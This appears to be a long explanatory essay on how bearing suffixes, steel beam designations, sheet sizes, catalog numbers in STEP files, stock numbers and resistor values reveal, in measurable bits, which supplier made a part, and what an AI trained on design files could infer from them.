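SKF has also changed its own seals. In the 2006 brochure, it introduced a new contact seal, RSH, to replace RS1 in sizes up to 6205, but kept RS1 for larger bearings in the series. SKF's *Added versatility as use of RSH heavy-duty seals is extended* explains that the lip of the old seal presses on the outer surface of the inner ring, while that of the new seal sits in a groove at the side, with a second lip to withstand high-pressure cleaning. The "2RS1" in 6205-2RS1/C3 is therefore a clue to the drawing's age as well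 as to the maker. The designer probably chose the bearing before the change or copied the code from an older drawing, but the code can't date the drawing firmly because SKF has also used 2RS1 on a stainless steel version, the W6205.

### How few makers there are

If 64 firms make deep groove ball bearings and all of them make a 6205, the base code 6205 carries 0 bits of information about the supplier, like the code for an M5 screw. If only SKF used the suffix 2RS1, the full code 6205-2RS1 would carry log2(64/1) = 6 bits.

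But bearing makers differ greatly in size, so 6 bits is too high. SKF's *2025 Annual and Sustainability Report* puts the world market at about 500 billion Swedish kronor and attributes more than half of it to SKF, Schaeffler, Timken, NSK, NTN and JTEKT. SKF is the largest of the six, so its share is at least their average, which is more than a twelfth of the market. The market-share version of the formula therefore gives less than log2(12), or about 3.6 bits, for learning that a bearing came from SKF, and less than 1 bit for learning only that it came from one of the six.

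France's competition authority found that bearing sales there were even more concentrated. Conseil de la concurrence's *Agreement on price in the sector of ball bearings* (2002) announced fines for six companies, including SKF, FAG and NSK, that had coordinated prices in the 1990s. The six had made nearly three quarters of French ball bearing sales in 1998. The largest must have had at least about an eighth of the market, so identifying it as a bearing's supplier gave roughly 3 bits of information at most. Five of the six firms on SKF's list also belonged to a car-bearing cartel that the European Commission penalized in 2014, according to Courthouse News' *Fine Tops $1.3 Billion for Ball Bearings Cartel*.

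These shares are by value, and the worldwide ones cover all rolling bearings. A 6205 is a cheap, mass-produced part that many small factories can make, so SKF's share of 6205s may well be lower than its share of the whole market. If it were below a twelfth, the suffix would carry more than 3.6 bits of information.

All of this measures how well the code identifies the catalog that the designer used. A buyer has a much wider choice of suppliers. With an interchange table, a buyer can read 6205-2RS1/C3 as a request for a 6205 with contact seals and extra clearance, and order a 6205DDUC3 from NSK. If 32 of the 64 firms make such a bearing, the code carries only 1 bit about who could fill the order. An AI learning from the drawing should use the larger figure, for the designer's catalog, because SKF's suffix is evidence about SKF even if the buyer orders from another firm. A designer who wanted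 to leave the choice of maker open could write "6205, contact seals on both sides, C3".

### Copied suffixes

The estimate for SKF depends on nobody else using its suffix, but sellers and makers often borrow each other's codes. The best-known example is 2RS, which many people use for any bearing with two rubber seals. Tuli-shop's *Bearing designation and comparison*, a table of eight brands, lists 2RS as the code of the brand ZEN and 2RSR as the code of both NKE and FAG. NSK uses DDU on its single-row bearings but 2RS on some double-row ones. If 16 of the 64 makers used 2RS, it would give only log2(64/16) = 2 bits of information about the maker.

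Sellers also copy more specific suffixes. The eMotorNations product page *6205-2RSH-C3, Rubber Sealed Deep Groove Ball Bearing 25x52x15mm* has SKF's suffix in its title and "Replacement by NTN" underneath. It also gives the performance class as SKF Explorer, an SKF trademark. ABF Store lists 6205-2RS1/C3, 6205-2RSH/C3 and the FAG-style 6205-2RSR-C3 as names for the same bearing. This helps customers who search by an old code, but in an AI's training data, such pages would attach different makers' suffixes to the same product.

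A suffix is therefore evidence of a maker, but it is weaker the more often people use it for other makers' bearings. Suppose that SKF makes one in twelve 6205s, that half of the drawings for machines with SKF bearings use the suffix 2RS1, and that one in fifty of the others do. The suffix is then 25 times as likely on a drawing for an SKF bearing, so seeing it raises the probability of SKF from about 8% to 69%. This is a gain of about 3.1 bits of information, compared with 3.6 if nobody copied the suffix. The copying rates are invented, but they suggest that moderate copying would preserve most of the information. Someone with thousands of drawings could also look for patterns across them, such as a firm that always uses SKF's suffixes.

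The bearing itself is better evidence. SKF marks almost all of its bearings with its trademark, the full designation, a coded date and the country of manufacture. But it advises customers who want to be sure a bearing is genuine to buy only from SKF or its authorized distributors.

Unlike the mark on a screw head, a bearing's full designation often appears in design files. SKF tells mechanics they can usually find it in machine drawings and equipment specifications. If the code on a bearing has worn away, they can measure the bore, outside diameter and width and look up the base code. As with an unlabelled screw, software could do the same from a CAD model and recover "6205", but usually not the suffix "2RS1".

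## Steel beams, sheet and bar

"W18×35" names a steel beam with an I-shaped cross-section. Unlike a bearing code, it has no suffix where a maker could put its own letters. The W stands for wide flange, and the flanges are the flat plates along the top and bottom of the beam. According to Nucor, the largest American steelmaker, the first number is the nominal depth and the second is the weight per foot, so a W18×35 is about 18 inches deep and weighs 35 pounds per foot. Some tables add the approximate flange width and write W18×35×6.

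The weight in a beam's designation is much more accurate than the depth. Steel Dynamics' *SDI Long Products Group Product Guide* (2025) lists a cross-section of 10.3 square inches for the W18×35, so a foot of it contains 10.3 × 12 ≈ 124 cubic inches of steel and, at 0.284 pounds per cubic inch, weighs about 35 pounds. Its depth is 17.70 inches, though, and a W18×258 is 21.46 inches deep, which is deeper than a W21×44.

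### One set of rolls, many beams

The odd depths make sense once one subtracts the flanges, which are 0.425 inches thick on the light beam and 2.300 on the heavy one:

17.70 − 2 × 0.425 = 16.85 inches

21.46 − 2 × 2.300 = 16.86 inches

The space between the flanges is practically the same in lighter and heavier beams made with the same rolls. A mill makes beams by squeezing hot steel between rolls, and the rolls that run inside the flanges set this distance. To make a heavier beam, the mill opens the gaps between the rolls, so the flanges and web come out thicker and the beam's outside dimensions increase.

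Beams therefore come in families, and Gerdau's *Product Handbook* (2025) divides the company's W18 beams into three. Those with flanges about 6 inches wide weigh 35, 40 or 46 pounds per foot, those with 7½-inch flanges weigh 50 to 71, and those with 11-inch flanges weigh 76 or more. A mill would need new rolls to make a beam 19 inches deep inside the flanges, even if that size suited some building perfectly.

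Switching between families takes time, so a mill rolls them in turn. At Nucor a cycle usually takes six to seven weeks, and a buyer who misses the closing date for a family has to wait for the next cycle. Nucor may skip rarely ordered sections if orders don't reach a threshold, so a beam can be in a mill's catalog and still be hard to get.

### A public list of mills

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), a trade association, runs a searchable availability table for beams. AISC's *Who makes the shapes you need?* covers the structural shapes that major producers sell in the United States and shows which mills make each one. Producers maintain their own entries. A shape with many producers is generally easy to get. If only one or two producers make it, the institute's magazine advises designers to ask a fabricator, the shop that cuts and drills the steel for a building, before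 specifying it.

*Shape Sense* (Modern Steel Construction, 2008) looks up which mills made two steel beams. Four made the W18×35 and one made the W18×311, a very heavy beam in the same series. The article also lists contact details for eleven producers. If those eleven are the starting pool, the W18×35 designation gave log2(11/4) ≈ 1.5 bits of information about the supplier, and the W18×311 designation gave log2(11/1) ≈ 3.5 bits.

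These numbers are historical and were already changing at the time. The table below adds figures from AISC's *Availability of Structural Steel Shapes* (January 2002) and Modern Steel Construction's *W-Shape Availability* (2006).

| January of | Producers listed | Making W18×35 | Bits | Making W18×311 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 13 | 4 | 1.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 2006 | 12 | 5 | 1.3 | 1 | 3.6 |
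| 2008 | 11 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The number of bits also depends on whether producers are counted as mills or as companies. Four of the eleven entries in 2008 had Nucor in their names and two had Steel Dynamics, so there were about seven companies. Counted by company, W18×311 carried log2(7), or 2.8 bits.

The W18×311 was a single-source part in all three years. About 35 of the nearly 300 W-shapes in the 2006 table had a single producer, and each of those weighed more than 110 pounds per foot. Nine of the twelve producers made the light W6×9 and W6×12, so those designations gave only log2(12/9), or 0.4 bits, of information about the producer. Someone who had never seen the table could make a fair guess, from a beam's weight alone, at how many producers rolled it.

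### The mills now

The list has since become much shorter. AISC's *Steel Supply Chain* attributes over 90% of American wide-flange production to three producers with five locations between them. Nucor (2019), in slides for a bridge-building forum, named the American beam producers as Nucor, Gerdau and Steel Dynamics. (Gerdau counts six domestic mills in its *Construction Solutions*, three of them its own. The institute may be leaving out Gerdau's mill in Cartersville, Georgia, which rolls nothing deeper than 14 inches.)

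All three companies list the W18×35, which Gerdau makes in Texas and Virginia. The W18×311 is still a specialty, since Gerdau's W18 beams stop at 211 pounds per foot and Steel Dynamics' at 258. Both beams appear in Nucor-Yamato Steel's *Bundling Practices*, a table last revised in 2018 for Nucor's Arkansas mill, and in ArcelorMittal's *Structural Shapes*, a chart of what the Luxembourg-based company ships to North America.

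Among these four companies, all offer W18×35, so specifying it gives log2(4/4) = 0 bits of information about the supplier. Only two offer W18×311, which gives log2(4/2) = 1 bit. If the job requires American steel, the pool shrinks to three companies and only Nucor offers W18×311, so specifying it gives log2(3/1), or about 1.6 bits.

These figures are lower than the ones for 2008 because there was less to find out. A reader of the drawing still knows at least as much about where the beam came from. Anyone who knows the industry can name the three likely companies before opening the drawing. The largest must have at least 30% of domestic production, so learning that a beam came from it gives at most log2(1/0.3), or 1.7 bits. In a concentrated industry, references to parts carry few bits, but an AI needs only a few to identify the supplier.

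Imports add somewhat to the pool of possible suppliers. According to Gerdau's *U.S. Steel Beam Final Imports*, the United States imported almost 49,000 tons of beams and similar shapes in July 2025. South Korea supplied 46% of them, followed by Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates. By comparison, Nucor's two beam mills have a combined capacity of over 3.25 million tons a year, or about 270,000 a month, according to the company's *Steel Beam*.

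Service centers, warehouses that buy in bulk from mills, supplied about 70% of structural steel for buildings in 2008. In *Searching for Value*, Stine (2009) notes that the fabricator decides whether to buy from a mill or a service center, depending on price, schedule and which suppliers it already deals with. Her article lists 21 service centers, at least seven of them subsidiaries of others on the list. Any of them might have had a W18×35 in stock, so a reader can't tell from the code on the drawing which one got the order.

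### Odd weights

A few beam names do identify the mill, much as seal suffixes can identify a bearing's maker. Steel Dynamics lists a W6×7.75 and a W6×10.48, and notes that neither is in the institute's manual or in ASTM A6, the standard that sets the dimensions of most W-shapes. Gerdau lists a W6×7.5 and a W6×10.4 with nearly the same dimensions. Each of these names appears in only one of the four companies' lists, so a W6×7.75 on a drawing narrows the four to Steel Dynamics, which is log2(4) = 2 bits of information.

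Other weights can help date a drawing. The 2006 table lists a W36×280 and a W36×300, where ArcelorMittal's newer chart lists a W36×282 and a W36×302. These appear to be the same beams with slightly corrected weights. An AI trained on enough dated drawings could learn roughly when the names changed, though this wouldn't help it find a mill.

### Gauges, sheets and bars

Sheet metal has an older and more confusing naming system. American shops often specify sheet thickness by gauge number, with higher numbers for thinner sheets. A 10-gauge steel sheet is about 0.135 inches thick (3.4 mm) and a 16-gauge sheet about 0.060 (1.5 mm). The steel gauge is based on weight, and 16 gauge means 2.5 pounds per square foot. Aluminum follows a different gauge, in which a 16-gauge sheet is only 0.051 inches thick, so "16 gauge" is ambiguous unless the metal is also named.

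Metric drawings give the thickness directly, usually as a round number such as 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 mm. A CAD model with walls 1.52 mm thick probably came from someone using American 16-gauge steel, while walls of exactly 1.5 mm suggest metric sheet. Software can detect this difference, though it is smaller than the thickness of a hair. It may indicate the designer's country or habits, but it doesn't identify the supplier, because thousands of merchants sell both.

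Sheets come in standard lengths and widths too. The most familiar American size is 4 × 8 feet (1,219 × 2,438 mm), while common metric sizes are 1,000 × 2,000, 1,250 × 2,500 and 1,500 × 3,000 mm. Bars are commonly 20 feet or 6 metres long. Nucor-Yamato's bundling table for beams covers lengths from 30 to 65 feet in five-foot steps, although ArcelorMittal accepts orders in four-inch increments.

Plate is thicker than sheet, and its availability depends on the combination of width, thickness and length. The National Steel Bridge Alliance's *Plate Availability* lists for bridge designers the greatest length available in each width and thickness, and three domestic mills can readily supply every length listed. A designer who stays within the table doesn't have to choose a mill, and the resulting drawing gives no information about which of the three made the plate.

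Buyers can get more than stock lists show. In its stock book, the steel distributor Norfolk Iron & Metal (2021) invites customers to ask about sizes and grades it doesn't list. But asking takes time, so a designer with a deadline will usually choose something listed.

### An inch too wide

Designers can waste less steel by choosing dimensions that fit stock sizes. For example, a 4 × 8 foot sheet measures 48 × 96 inches, so a shop can cut it into eight square panels 24 inches on a side, two across and four along, with nothing left over if we ignore the width of the cut.

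Now make the panels 25 inches on a side. Only one fits across the sheet and three fit along it. The sheet yields three panels, which use

3 × 25² / (48 × 96) = 1,875 / 4,608 ≈ 41%

of the metal. Each panel is 8.5% larger in area than before but needs 2.7 times as much sheet. A good shop would cut smaller parts from the leftover strip, so the real loss is lower if it has smaller parts to make.

Any engineer who sees the quote will ask whether the panel could be 24 inches wide. It will end up slightly narrower, perhaps 23¾ inches, because each cut removes some metal. Over many such decisions, designs drift towards fractions of the stock sheet. A histogram of panel widths would show many panels just under 24 inches and few just above, and an AI could infer the width of the sheet from that drop without reading the word "sheet".

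The step would come at a different panel size in Germany. Two panels 610 mm square measure 1,220 mm side by side, which is too wide for the 1,219 mm American sheet. The American shop gets three panels per sheet, while a shop with 1,250 × 2,500 mm sheets gets eight.

The same applies to the length of bars. A 20-foot bar yields four 59-inch pieces but only three 61-inch pieces, which leaves 57 inches, almost a quarter of the bar. The drift is probably weaker for bars because a short offcut is easier to use up than an awkward strip of sheet.

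### Which sizes to stock

Merchants and mills have to choose their sizes in advance, as Renard did with his ropes. Operations researchers call this the assortment problem. Every extra size adds storage, handling and changeover costs, but with fewer sizes, more customers have to buy something bigger than they need. The aim is to find the set of sizes with the lowest total cost.

Suppose that customers need plate 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 mm thick in equal amounts, and that a merchant has room for two thicknesses. One has to be 8 mm, or the 8 mm customers get nothing. If the other is 5 mm, the 4 mm customers get 1 mm too much, the 6 mm customers get 2 and the 7 mm customers get 1, for a total of 4. If the other is 6 mm, the excess is 2 + 1 + 1, which is also 4. Stocking 4 or 7 mm instead gives a total of 6. The merchant should therefore stock either 5 or 6 mm, which are equally good by this measure.

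If three times as many customers need 6 mm, the tie breaks in favor of 6 mm. Stocking 6 mm still gives an excess of 4, while stocking 5 mm now gives 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8. Once 6 mm is in stock, designers who could have used 5.5 or 6 mm will specify 6 mm, which adds to the demand for it, so a small early advantage for one size can last for a century.

When there are many sizes, a formula gives the best spacing. Let K be the cost of keeping one more size, c the cost of each extra millimetre on one item, and f(x) the number of items people need per millimetre of range around size x. If neighbouring stock sizes are h apart, a customer gets h/2 too much on average, so the cost per millimetre of range is

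K/h + c f(x) h/2.

This is lowest when

h = √(2K / (c f(x))).

The sizes should therefore be closer together where demand is higher, and four times the demand halves the gap. If demand f(x) is inversely proportional to the square of the size x, the gap h grows in proportion to x, and the sizes keep a constant ratio, as the preferred numbers do. Demand follows this pattern when each doubling of size accounts for the same total weight of steel.

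In *Proposed Metric Wide-Flange Shape Series* (1992), a report for AISC, the structural engineer Charles Schilling proposed replacing the 295 American W-shapes with 139 metric ones. Most buyers of a discontinued shape would switch to another that could do the same job. With demand concentrated on fewer shapes, mills could roll each one for longer or more often, and everyone would have less to store. Schilling used sales data to decide which overlapping columns to drop.

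His main series has 40 beams, from 15.5 to 1,186 kilograms per metre. The average ratio between neighbours is

(1186/15.5)^(1/39) ≈ 1.12,

which is almost exactly the ratio of R20, the preferred series with twenty steps to each factor of ten. But the individual steps range from 6% to 23%. Schilling wanted mills to produce every shape with rolls they already had, and most of the main series consists of metric conversions of existing American beams. The old families limited how even the spacing could be.

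The industry didn't adopt the reduced list, and ArcelorMittal's chart still contains about 290 W-shapes in inches and pounds. From the assortment problem, anyone could predict a few dozen widely used beams with weights roughly 10% to 15% apart, but not that one of them would weigh 35 pounds per foot and fit a set of rolls with 16.85 inches between the flanges.

### Counting beams

An AI trained on building designs would encounter the W18×35 constantly and the W18×311 hardly ever. It could reasonably infer that the first is easier to buy, and in this case it would be right. Designers' habits sharpen the contrast. *Shape Sense* advises engineers to repeat the same few shapes throughout a project, because larger orders are cheaper and workers can cut and erect identical beams faster. A popular shape may appear a thousand times in a single tower, so it would be better to count the projects that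 use a shape than the number of beams.

How often a beam appears in drawings is a noisy sign of its availability, though, because the count also reflects structural need, price and labor. Few buildings need a beam that weighs 311 pounds per foot, so the W18×311 would be rare in drawings even if every mill in the country made it. Stine points out that the lightest beam is often not the cheapest, since a heavier one with a thicker web may save the shop from welding on stiffeners.

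The number of mills making a particular beam also changes over time. In 2006 four producers made the W18×45, as many as made the W18×35 in 2008. Gerdau, Steel Dynamics and ArcelorMittal no longer list the W18×45. It would look like an ordinary beam in a collection of drawings from that period, and an AI trained on those drawings might keep specifying it long after most mills had stopped making it.

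An AI can't learn the names of steel mills by counting standard shapes, however many drawings it reads. If Nucor and Gerdau exchanged all their mills, designers would have no reason to change any W18×35 in their drawings. The 2002 availability table lists TXI Chaparral in Midlothian, Texas, as a producer. Gerdau now owns that mill and still rolls the W18×35 there, so a drawing from 2002 needs no correction, though the producer's name in the table had to be updated.

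## Catalog numbers and downloadable supplier models

A designer can specify a W18×35 beam without knowing who makes it, but a catalog number refers to a part sold by a particular firm. An engineer who uses a catalog number has usually visited that firm's website. CAD programs have made using these numbers so convenient that a seller's number can end up in a design without anyone typing it.

Suppose an engineer working in Fusion, a CAD program, needs a stainless steel M5 screw 90 mm long. Autodesk's *Insert McMaster-Carr Component dialog* explains the steps. A menu command opens the website of McMaster-Carr, an American distributor, inside the program. The engineer finds the screw, clicks its part number, 91292A200, picks a file format and clicks Save to insert it into the design. The engineer can then edit only the screw's part number, name and description.

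McMaster-Carr offers over 250,000 downloadable models. TraceParts, a French company that publishes other firms' catalogs, has a library covering over 130 million part numbers from more than 1,100 manufacturers, according to Onshape. Some manufacturers also run their own libraries. Carr Lane, which makes clamps and locating pins, has models of over 18,000 components, and visitors search for them by Carr Lane's own part numbers, such as CL-1-RP.

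### Inside a STEP file

Most suppliers offer their models in STEP, a text format that nearly every CAD program can read. The invented excerpt below describes the M5 screw that a distributor sells as AB-1047, and the notes between /* and */ identify the fields.

```
HEADER;
FILE_NAME('AB-1047.step',        /* file name */
  '2021-03-09T10:15:00',         /* time stamp */
  ('Web catalog'),               /* author */
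  ('Aldous and Brown Ltd'),      /* organization */
  'Converter 3.1',               /* software that wrote the file */
  'CAD program 2021',            /* system the data came from */
  '');                           /* authorization */
ENDSEC;
DATA;
#10=PRODUCT('AB-1047',           /* product id: the part number */
  'SCREW M5X30 ISO 4762',        /* product name */
  'Steel, class 8.8',            /* description */
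  (#20));                        /* link to context data */
#40=ORGANIZATION('AB','Aldous and Brown Ltd','company');
#41=ORGANIZATION_ROLE('id owner');
#42=APPLIED_ORGANIZATION_ASSIGNMENT(#40,#41,(#10));
```

The last three lines link the part number to the organization that assigned it. A 2002 guide on the site of MBx-IF, an industry forum for exchanging engineering data, strongly recommends including this link, because two firms may use the same number for different parts. An AI can read both the code and the seller's name in these lines, whereas a bare AB-1047 doesn't include the seller's name.

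Real files are often less complete. ISO specifies what goes in the file name and time stamp fields but not in the other header fields. Schroff (2008), a German maker of electronics enclosures, published a panel as 40304-075.STEP, with "Schroff GmbH" as the organization and "IT-Service" as the author. Another Schroff file from the same year, 10501-016.STEP, has the same entries. An AI could learn from a few files like these that numbers with five digits, a hyphen and three more digits may be Schroff's.

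The header's author and organization fields can also be blank. *Screw, Socket Head Cap, 1/4-20 UNC-2A X 2.5 Long* (2009) is a design from LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, whose engineers reworked an ordinary screw by rounding the end. The file carries LIGO's drawing number, D030021, but both fields contain only a space. The drawing specifies a stock screw as the starting part but doesn't list a supplier.

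### From the file to the assembly

The supplier's identity can disappear at several points after the download.

| Where it sits | Example | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| File name | AB-1047.step | Renaming the file or merging it into an assembly |
| STEP header | Aldous and Brown Ltd | Exporting the assembly, which writes a new header |
| Product id and name | AB-1047 | Typing an in-house number over it |
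| Parts-list attributes | Vendor, order number | Moving the model through a format that drops them |
| Geometry | A hinge's hole spacing | Redrawing or simplifying the part |

When an engineer exports a whole machine as one STEP file, the header usually describes the engineer's own firm, but each component often keeps its own product entry. A gearbox file may therefore have one company's name at the top and the catalog numbers of twenty others further down. How dataset builders process the files determines whether an AI reads the catalog numbers.

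The parts list is less reliable. Onshape warns that STEP and other neutral formats don't fill it in automatically, so designers have to enter the data by hand, while models in a program's native format do fill it in. Onshape was promoting its own TraceParts app, which inserts native models. *Using the Standard Mechanical Parts Library*, from the machine component supplier MISUMI, describes a tool that updates the part number when an engineer changes a part's dimensions in SolidWorks, another CAD program, and offers to save the file under the new number. But in *McMaster Carr PLUG IN for ONSHAPE*, on the Onshape forum, one user still wished for downloaded parts that came with the vendor field filled in.

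A part's geometry is the trace of its supplier that is hardest to erase by accident. Many hinges follow no dimensional standard, so makers choose their own leaf sizes and hole spacings. If 64 firms make hinges of roughly the right size and only eight of them put the holes 37 mm apart, that spacing gives log2(64/8) = 3 bits of information about the supplier. If only two of the eight use leaves 2.5 mm thick, the two measurements together give 5 bits.

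When a part follows a standard, its geometry can reveal little about its supplier. Schroff's panel is 483 mm wide and 88.1 mm high, with holes 465 mm apart horizontally and 76.2 mm apart vertically. These are the dimensions of a two-unit panel for the ordinary 19-inch equipment rack. Many firms make such panels, so almost all the information about Schroff is in the text.

Engineers also simplify the models they download. In *Standard Parts*, on the Onshape forum, one engineer complains that McMaster-Carr's models are "too pretty". A plate with 30 bolts takes 10 megabytes with the threads modelled and half a megabyte without. Removing the threads loses some evidence of where a screw model came from, but nobody would remove the holes from a hinge, because other parts have to line up with them.

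Even a detailed model may not show how the factory drew its part. A user in the plug-in thread said McMaster-Carr's representatives had told them that the company's own staff redraw each part for each CAD program. If so, any peculiarities in the model come from the distributor's staff.

### Why the models are free

Suppliers spend money on drawing good models in the hope that a designer who places a model in a design will order the part. PARTsolutions' *Money in the Bank* explains that the model adds the maker's name and exact part number to the parts list. That list goes to the purchasing department, where a buyer who already has a number to order has little reason to shop around.

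*McMaster-Carr SOLIDWORKS Add-In* (Bubb, 2024) describes a free tool from McMaster-Carr that automatically adds each inserted component to an order. The engineer can check and place the order without leaving the CAD program.

The published sales figures are weaker evidence. PARTsolutions belongs to CADENAS, which sells online catalogs to manufacturers, and its headline is that downloads turn into sales 82% of the time. The company had asked engineers from more than 500 companies whether the physical part ultimately gets purchased when they download a model, and 82% answered yes. That is a share of engineers, not of downloads. Suppose 100 engineers download ten models each. If 82 of them buy three of their ten parts and the other 18 buy none, then

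82 × 3 / 1,000 ≈ 25%

of downloads lead to a purchase, although 82 engineers could honestly have answered yes.

PARTsolutions' *2015 Industrial Sales and Marketing Report Reveals Engineers Purchase 16.7 Parts* has a similar problem. The survey asked how many parts a company typically buys once an engineer has specified one for a design, so the 16.7 average leaves out downloads that led to no purchase. If three-quarters of all downloads led to none, the average would be about four parts per download.

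TraceParts (2021) claims that customers buy 90% of the parts they download. The figure comes from a survey of 2,563 designers and engineers on its own platform, who presumably like the service more than most. Neither company shows that the free model caused the sale, since an engineer who has already decided on a Carr Lane clamp will also download Carr Lane's model of it. TraceParts comes closer with its finding that some 54% of respondents said they would look elsewhere if their current supplier didn't offer models.

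To infer suppliers from designs, we need to know how often designers order from the supplier whose model they use, whether or not the model caused the sale. Designers can use a supplier's models without ordering from it if it is in another country. A British user in the plug-in thread found McMaster-Carr useful for models but impractical for ordering, and noted that the parts available in another country often differ slightly. A McMaster-Carr number in a British design may only mean that the designer needed a model of roughly the right shape.

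Parts from suppliers' libraries are also not a random sample. *Fastener Standards*, a guide for student robotics teams, tells them to use Onshape's built-in library first and go to McMaster-Carr when that library lacks the right size or type. Teams that follow this advice will have plain designations on their common screws and McMaster-Carr numbers on the unusual ones.

### Makers' numbers and distributors' numbers

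The catalog number CL-1-RP identifies the part's maker, because Carr Lane makes the part and assigned the number. An outsider can identify the distributor of a screw from the number 91292A200, but learns almost nothing about which factory made the screw.

Wikipedia's *McMaster Carr* states that the company tries to obscure the makers and brands of most of its products. A customer on The Garage Journal, a forum, suggests that the company changes suppliers often and leaves out brands to avoid updating the catalog. Customers there and on Eng-Tips, an engineering forum, report that McMaster-Carr will usually identify the maker if asked. However, that information is in the company's purchasing records and can't be found in the CAD files.

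Databases can list distributors as manufacturers. The *McMaster-Carr* page on Octopart, a parts search site, lists the distributor under manufacturers, with 1,947 products. An AI that learned from such a page would mistake McMaster-Carr for a manufacturer.

Other sellers can also use a distributor's number to describe their own parts. SKDIN's *18-8 Stainless Steel Socket Head Screws* lists an M5×90 screw under the seller's own number, 0014FA00325, and gives 91292A200 as the McMaster-Carr equivalent. The page title includes the McMaster-Carr number so that customers who search for it will find SKDIN's screw. As with SKF's bearing suffixes, the number is slightly weaker evidence of where a part came from because other sellers copy it.

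Many companies replace both kinds of number with their own. The guide on MBx-IF's site describes three kinds of drawing that do this. An envelope drawing gives a bought part a new number. A specification control drawing sets out requirements and recommends sources, while a source control drawing restricts buyers to approved suppliers. If a source control drawing approves two firms out of 64, it carries log2(64/2) = 5 bits of information about the supplier, but the in-house number alone carries none.

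STEP can record the link between an in-house part and the vendor's part in an entry named "supplied item". In other cases the link stays in a company database. prostep ivip's *Supplier Parts and Supplier Part Selection*, a guideline for vehicle wiring harnesses, covers the case where parts from several suppliers meet a carmaker's specification. The harness manufacturer chooses one, perhaps because it is available locally, and records the choice separately. PDM-IF's *Exchange of multiple identifiers and multiple languages* (2025) covers partners who agree on a common part number, which each must then match to its own.

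### Codes that belong to no seller

A company can avoid sellers' numbers by using a code defined in a standard, such as the part identifying number for fasteners in American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard B18.24. The code describes the fastener itself, so the same screw gets the same number whoever makes it, and the number reveals no more about the supplier than "ISO 4762 M5×30 8.8" does. IHS Markit's *3D CAD Industry Standards* (2019) advertises models for these numbers, covering over 700 types of fastener.

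NATO stock numbers are also vendor-neutral, but each one is linked to a list of vendors. Armed forces buy identical parts from many firms under different part numbers, so a depot could run out of a gasket while holding a hundred of them under another number. Government cataloguers therefore define an "item of supply" by what it is and what it fits, and give it one 13-digit number, regardless of who makes it.

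In the invented number 5305-99-123-4567, the first four digits are the supply class for screws. The next two show which country's cataloguing bureau assigned the number, in this case the United Kingdom's. The other seven identify the item but have no meaning of their own, so a reader can't tell from the number who makes the screw.

That information is in a separate file, which might have these entries:

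| Stock number | Company code | Company's part number |
|---|---|---|
| 5305-99-123-4567 | K0AB1 | 77-530 |
| 5305-99-123-4567 | D0CD2 | 0912-M5-30 |
| 5305-99-123-4567 | 0EF34 | SHC530 |

Each company has a five-character code, which Americans call a CAGE (Commercial and Government Entity) code, and another list gives the firm's name and address. With both lists, a reader can narrow 64 possible makers to three, which is a gain of log2(64/3), or about 4.4 bits. Without them, the reader gains 0 bits from the stock number if all 64 firms make screws.

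The file is an availability table for an enormous range of parts. Someone can look up a stock number to find the part's makers, or a company code to find everything a firm supplies. They can also find apparent single-source parts by searching for stock numbers with only one row, though some of those parts will have other makers that nobody has registered.

This is close to the map of industry that a developer of a design-only AI might want to exclude. But the United States government publishes much of its own catalog, and commercial websites copy it, so a large web scrape probably includes a good part of the table.

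### Numbers that go out of date

The time stamp in a STEP file shows when the file was created, not whether the part is still on sale. Schroff's panel file dates from December 2008, when the company belonged to the American group Pentair. In 2018 Pentair spun off Schroff as part of a new company, nVent. The brand survived, so a buyer could still trace the panel, but a map of industry based on the file would wrongly show Pentair as Schroff's owner.

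In a drawing, LIGO (2010) requires holes for Helicoils, coiled wire inserts that strengthen a thread, to be prepared according to "Emhart Helicoil product catalog, HC2000, Rev. 4". Emhart's parent company, Black & Decker, had merged with Stanley four months earlier, and the business later became Stanley Engineered Fastening. Anyone following the drawing today would need an old edition of a catalog issued under the firm's former name.

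Sellers also withdraw and revise products. McMaster-Carr runs a data service for customers, and one of its commands returns the part numbers on a customer's list that have changed since a given date. If a seller withdrew 5% of its numbers each year, the share still valid after ten years would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%,

and after twenty years it would be about 36%. The 5% is a guess, and it probably varies a lot between screws and motors. Stock changes much faster, and a part can be unavailable for months while its number stays the same.

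A distributor's part number may last longer than a manufacturer's. If the Garage Journal customer is right, McMaster-Carr can switch factories and keep selling the new screws as 91292A200, so the number in an old design would still work. Vendor-neutral codes also get replaced. According to IHS Markit, B18.24 superseded three earlier standards in 2005, and its catalog matches the old 24-digit ASME numbers to the new 18-digit ones.

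An AI that learned part numbers by counting them would favor old ones, as with the W18×45 beam. Suppose a hinge was sold from 2000 to 2017 and appeared in 100 new designs a year, and its replacement did the same from 2018 to 2025. The collection would contain 1,800 designs with the withdrawn number and 800 with the current one. Dates would help the AI notice the change, unless engineers had kept copying the old hinge from earlier drawings.

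## Resistors and chips on a circuit board

Electronics engineers usually begin designing a circuit board by drawing a schematic, which shows the parts the board needs and how their pins connect, and decide later where each part goes. Even a small schematic includes some parts that dozens of firms make and others that only one company makes.

Take a board that logs the climate in a greenhouse. It might contain:

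- an STM32F103C8T6, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) from STMicroelectronics
- a BME280, Bosch's sensor for temperature, humidity and pressure
- a 24LC256, a memory chip from Microchip, to store the readings
- an AMS1117-3.3, a regulator that turns the 5 volts from a USB socket into 3.3
- two 4.7 kΩ resistors, a 330 Ω resistor for a warning light, and some small capacitors

The sensor and the memory exchange data with the microcontroller over I²C, a standard two-wire connection. The 4.7 kΩ resistors hold those wires at 3.3 volts whenever no chip is pulling them low.

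### Why 4.7 and not 4.6

Resistor values follow the E-series, set out in the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60063. The E12 series has twelve values for each factor of ten. It works like the preferred numbers for screws, with a ratio of 10^(1/12), or about 1.21, so the value n steps above 1 should be 10^(n/12).

| n | 10^(n/12) | Rounded | E12 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
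| 1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 2.6 | **2.7** |
| 6 | 3.16 | 3.2 | **3.3** |
| 7 | 3.83 | 3.8 | **3.9** |
| 8 | 4.64 | 4.6 | **4.7** |
| 9 | 5.62 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.81 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
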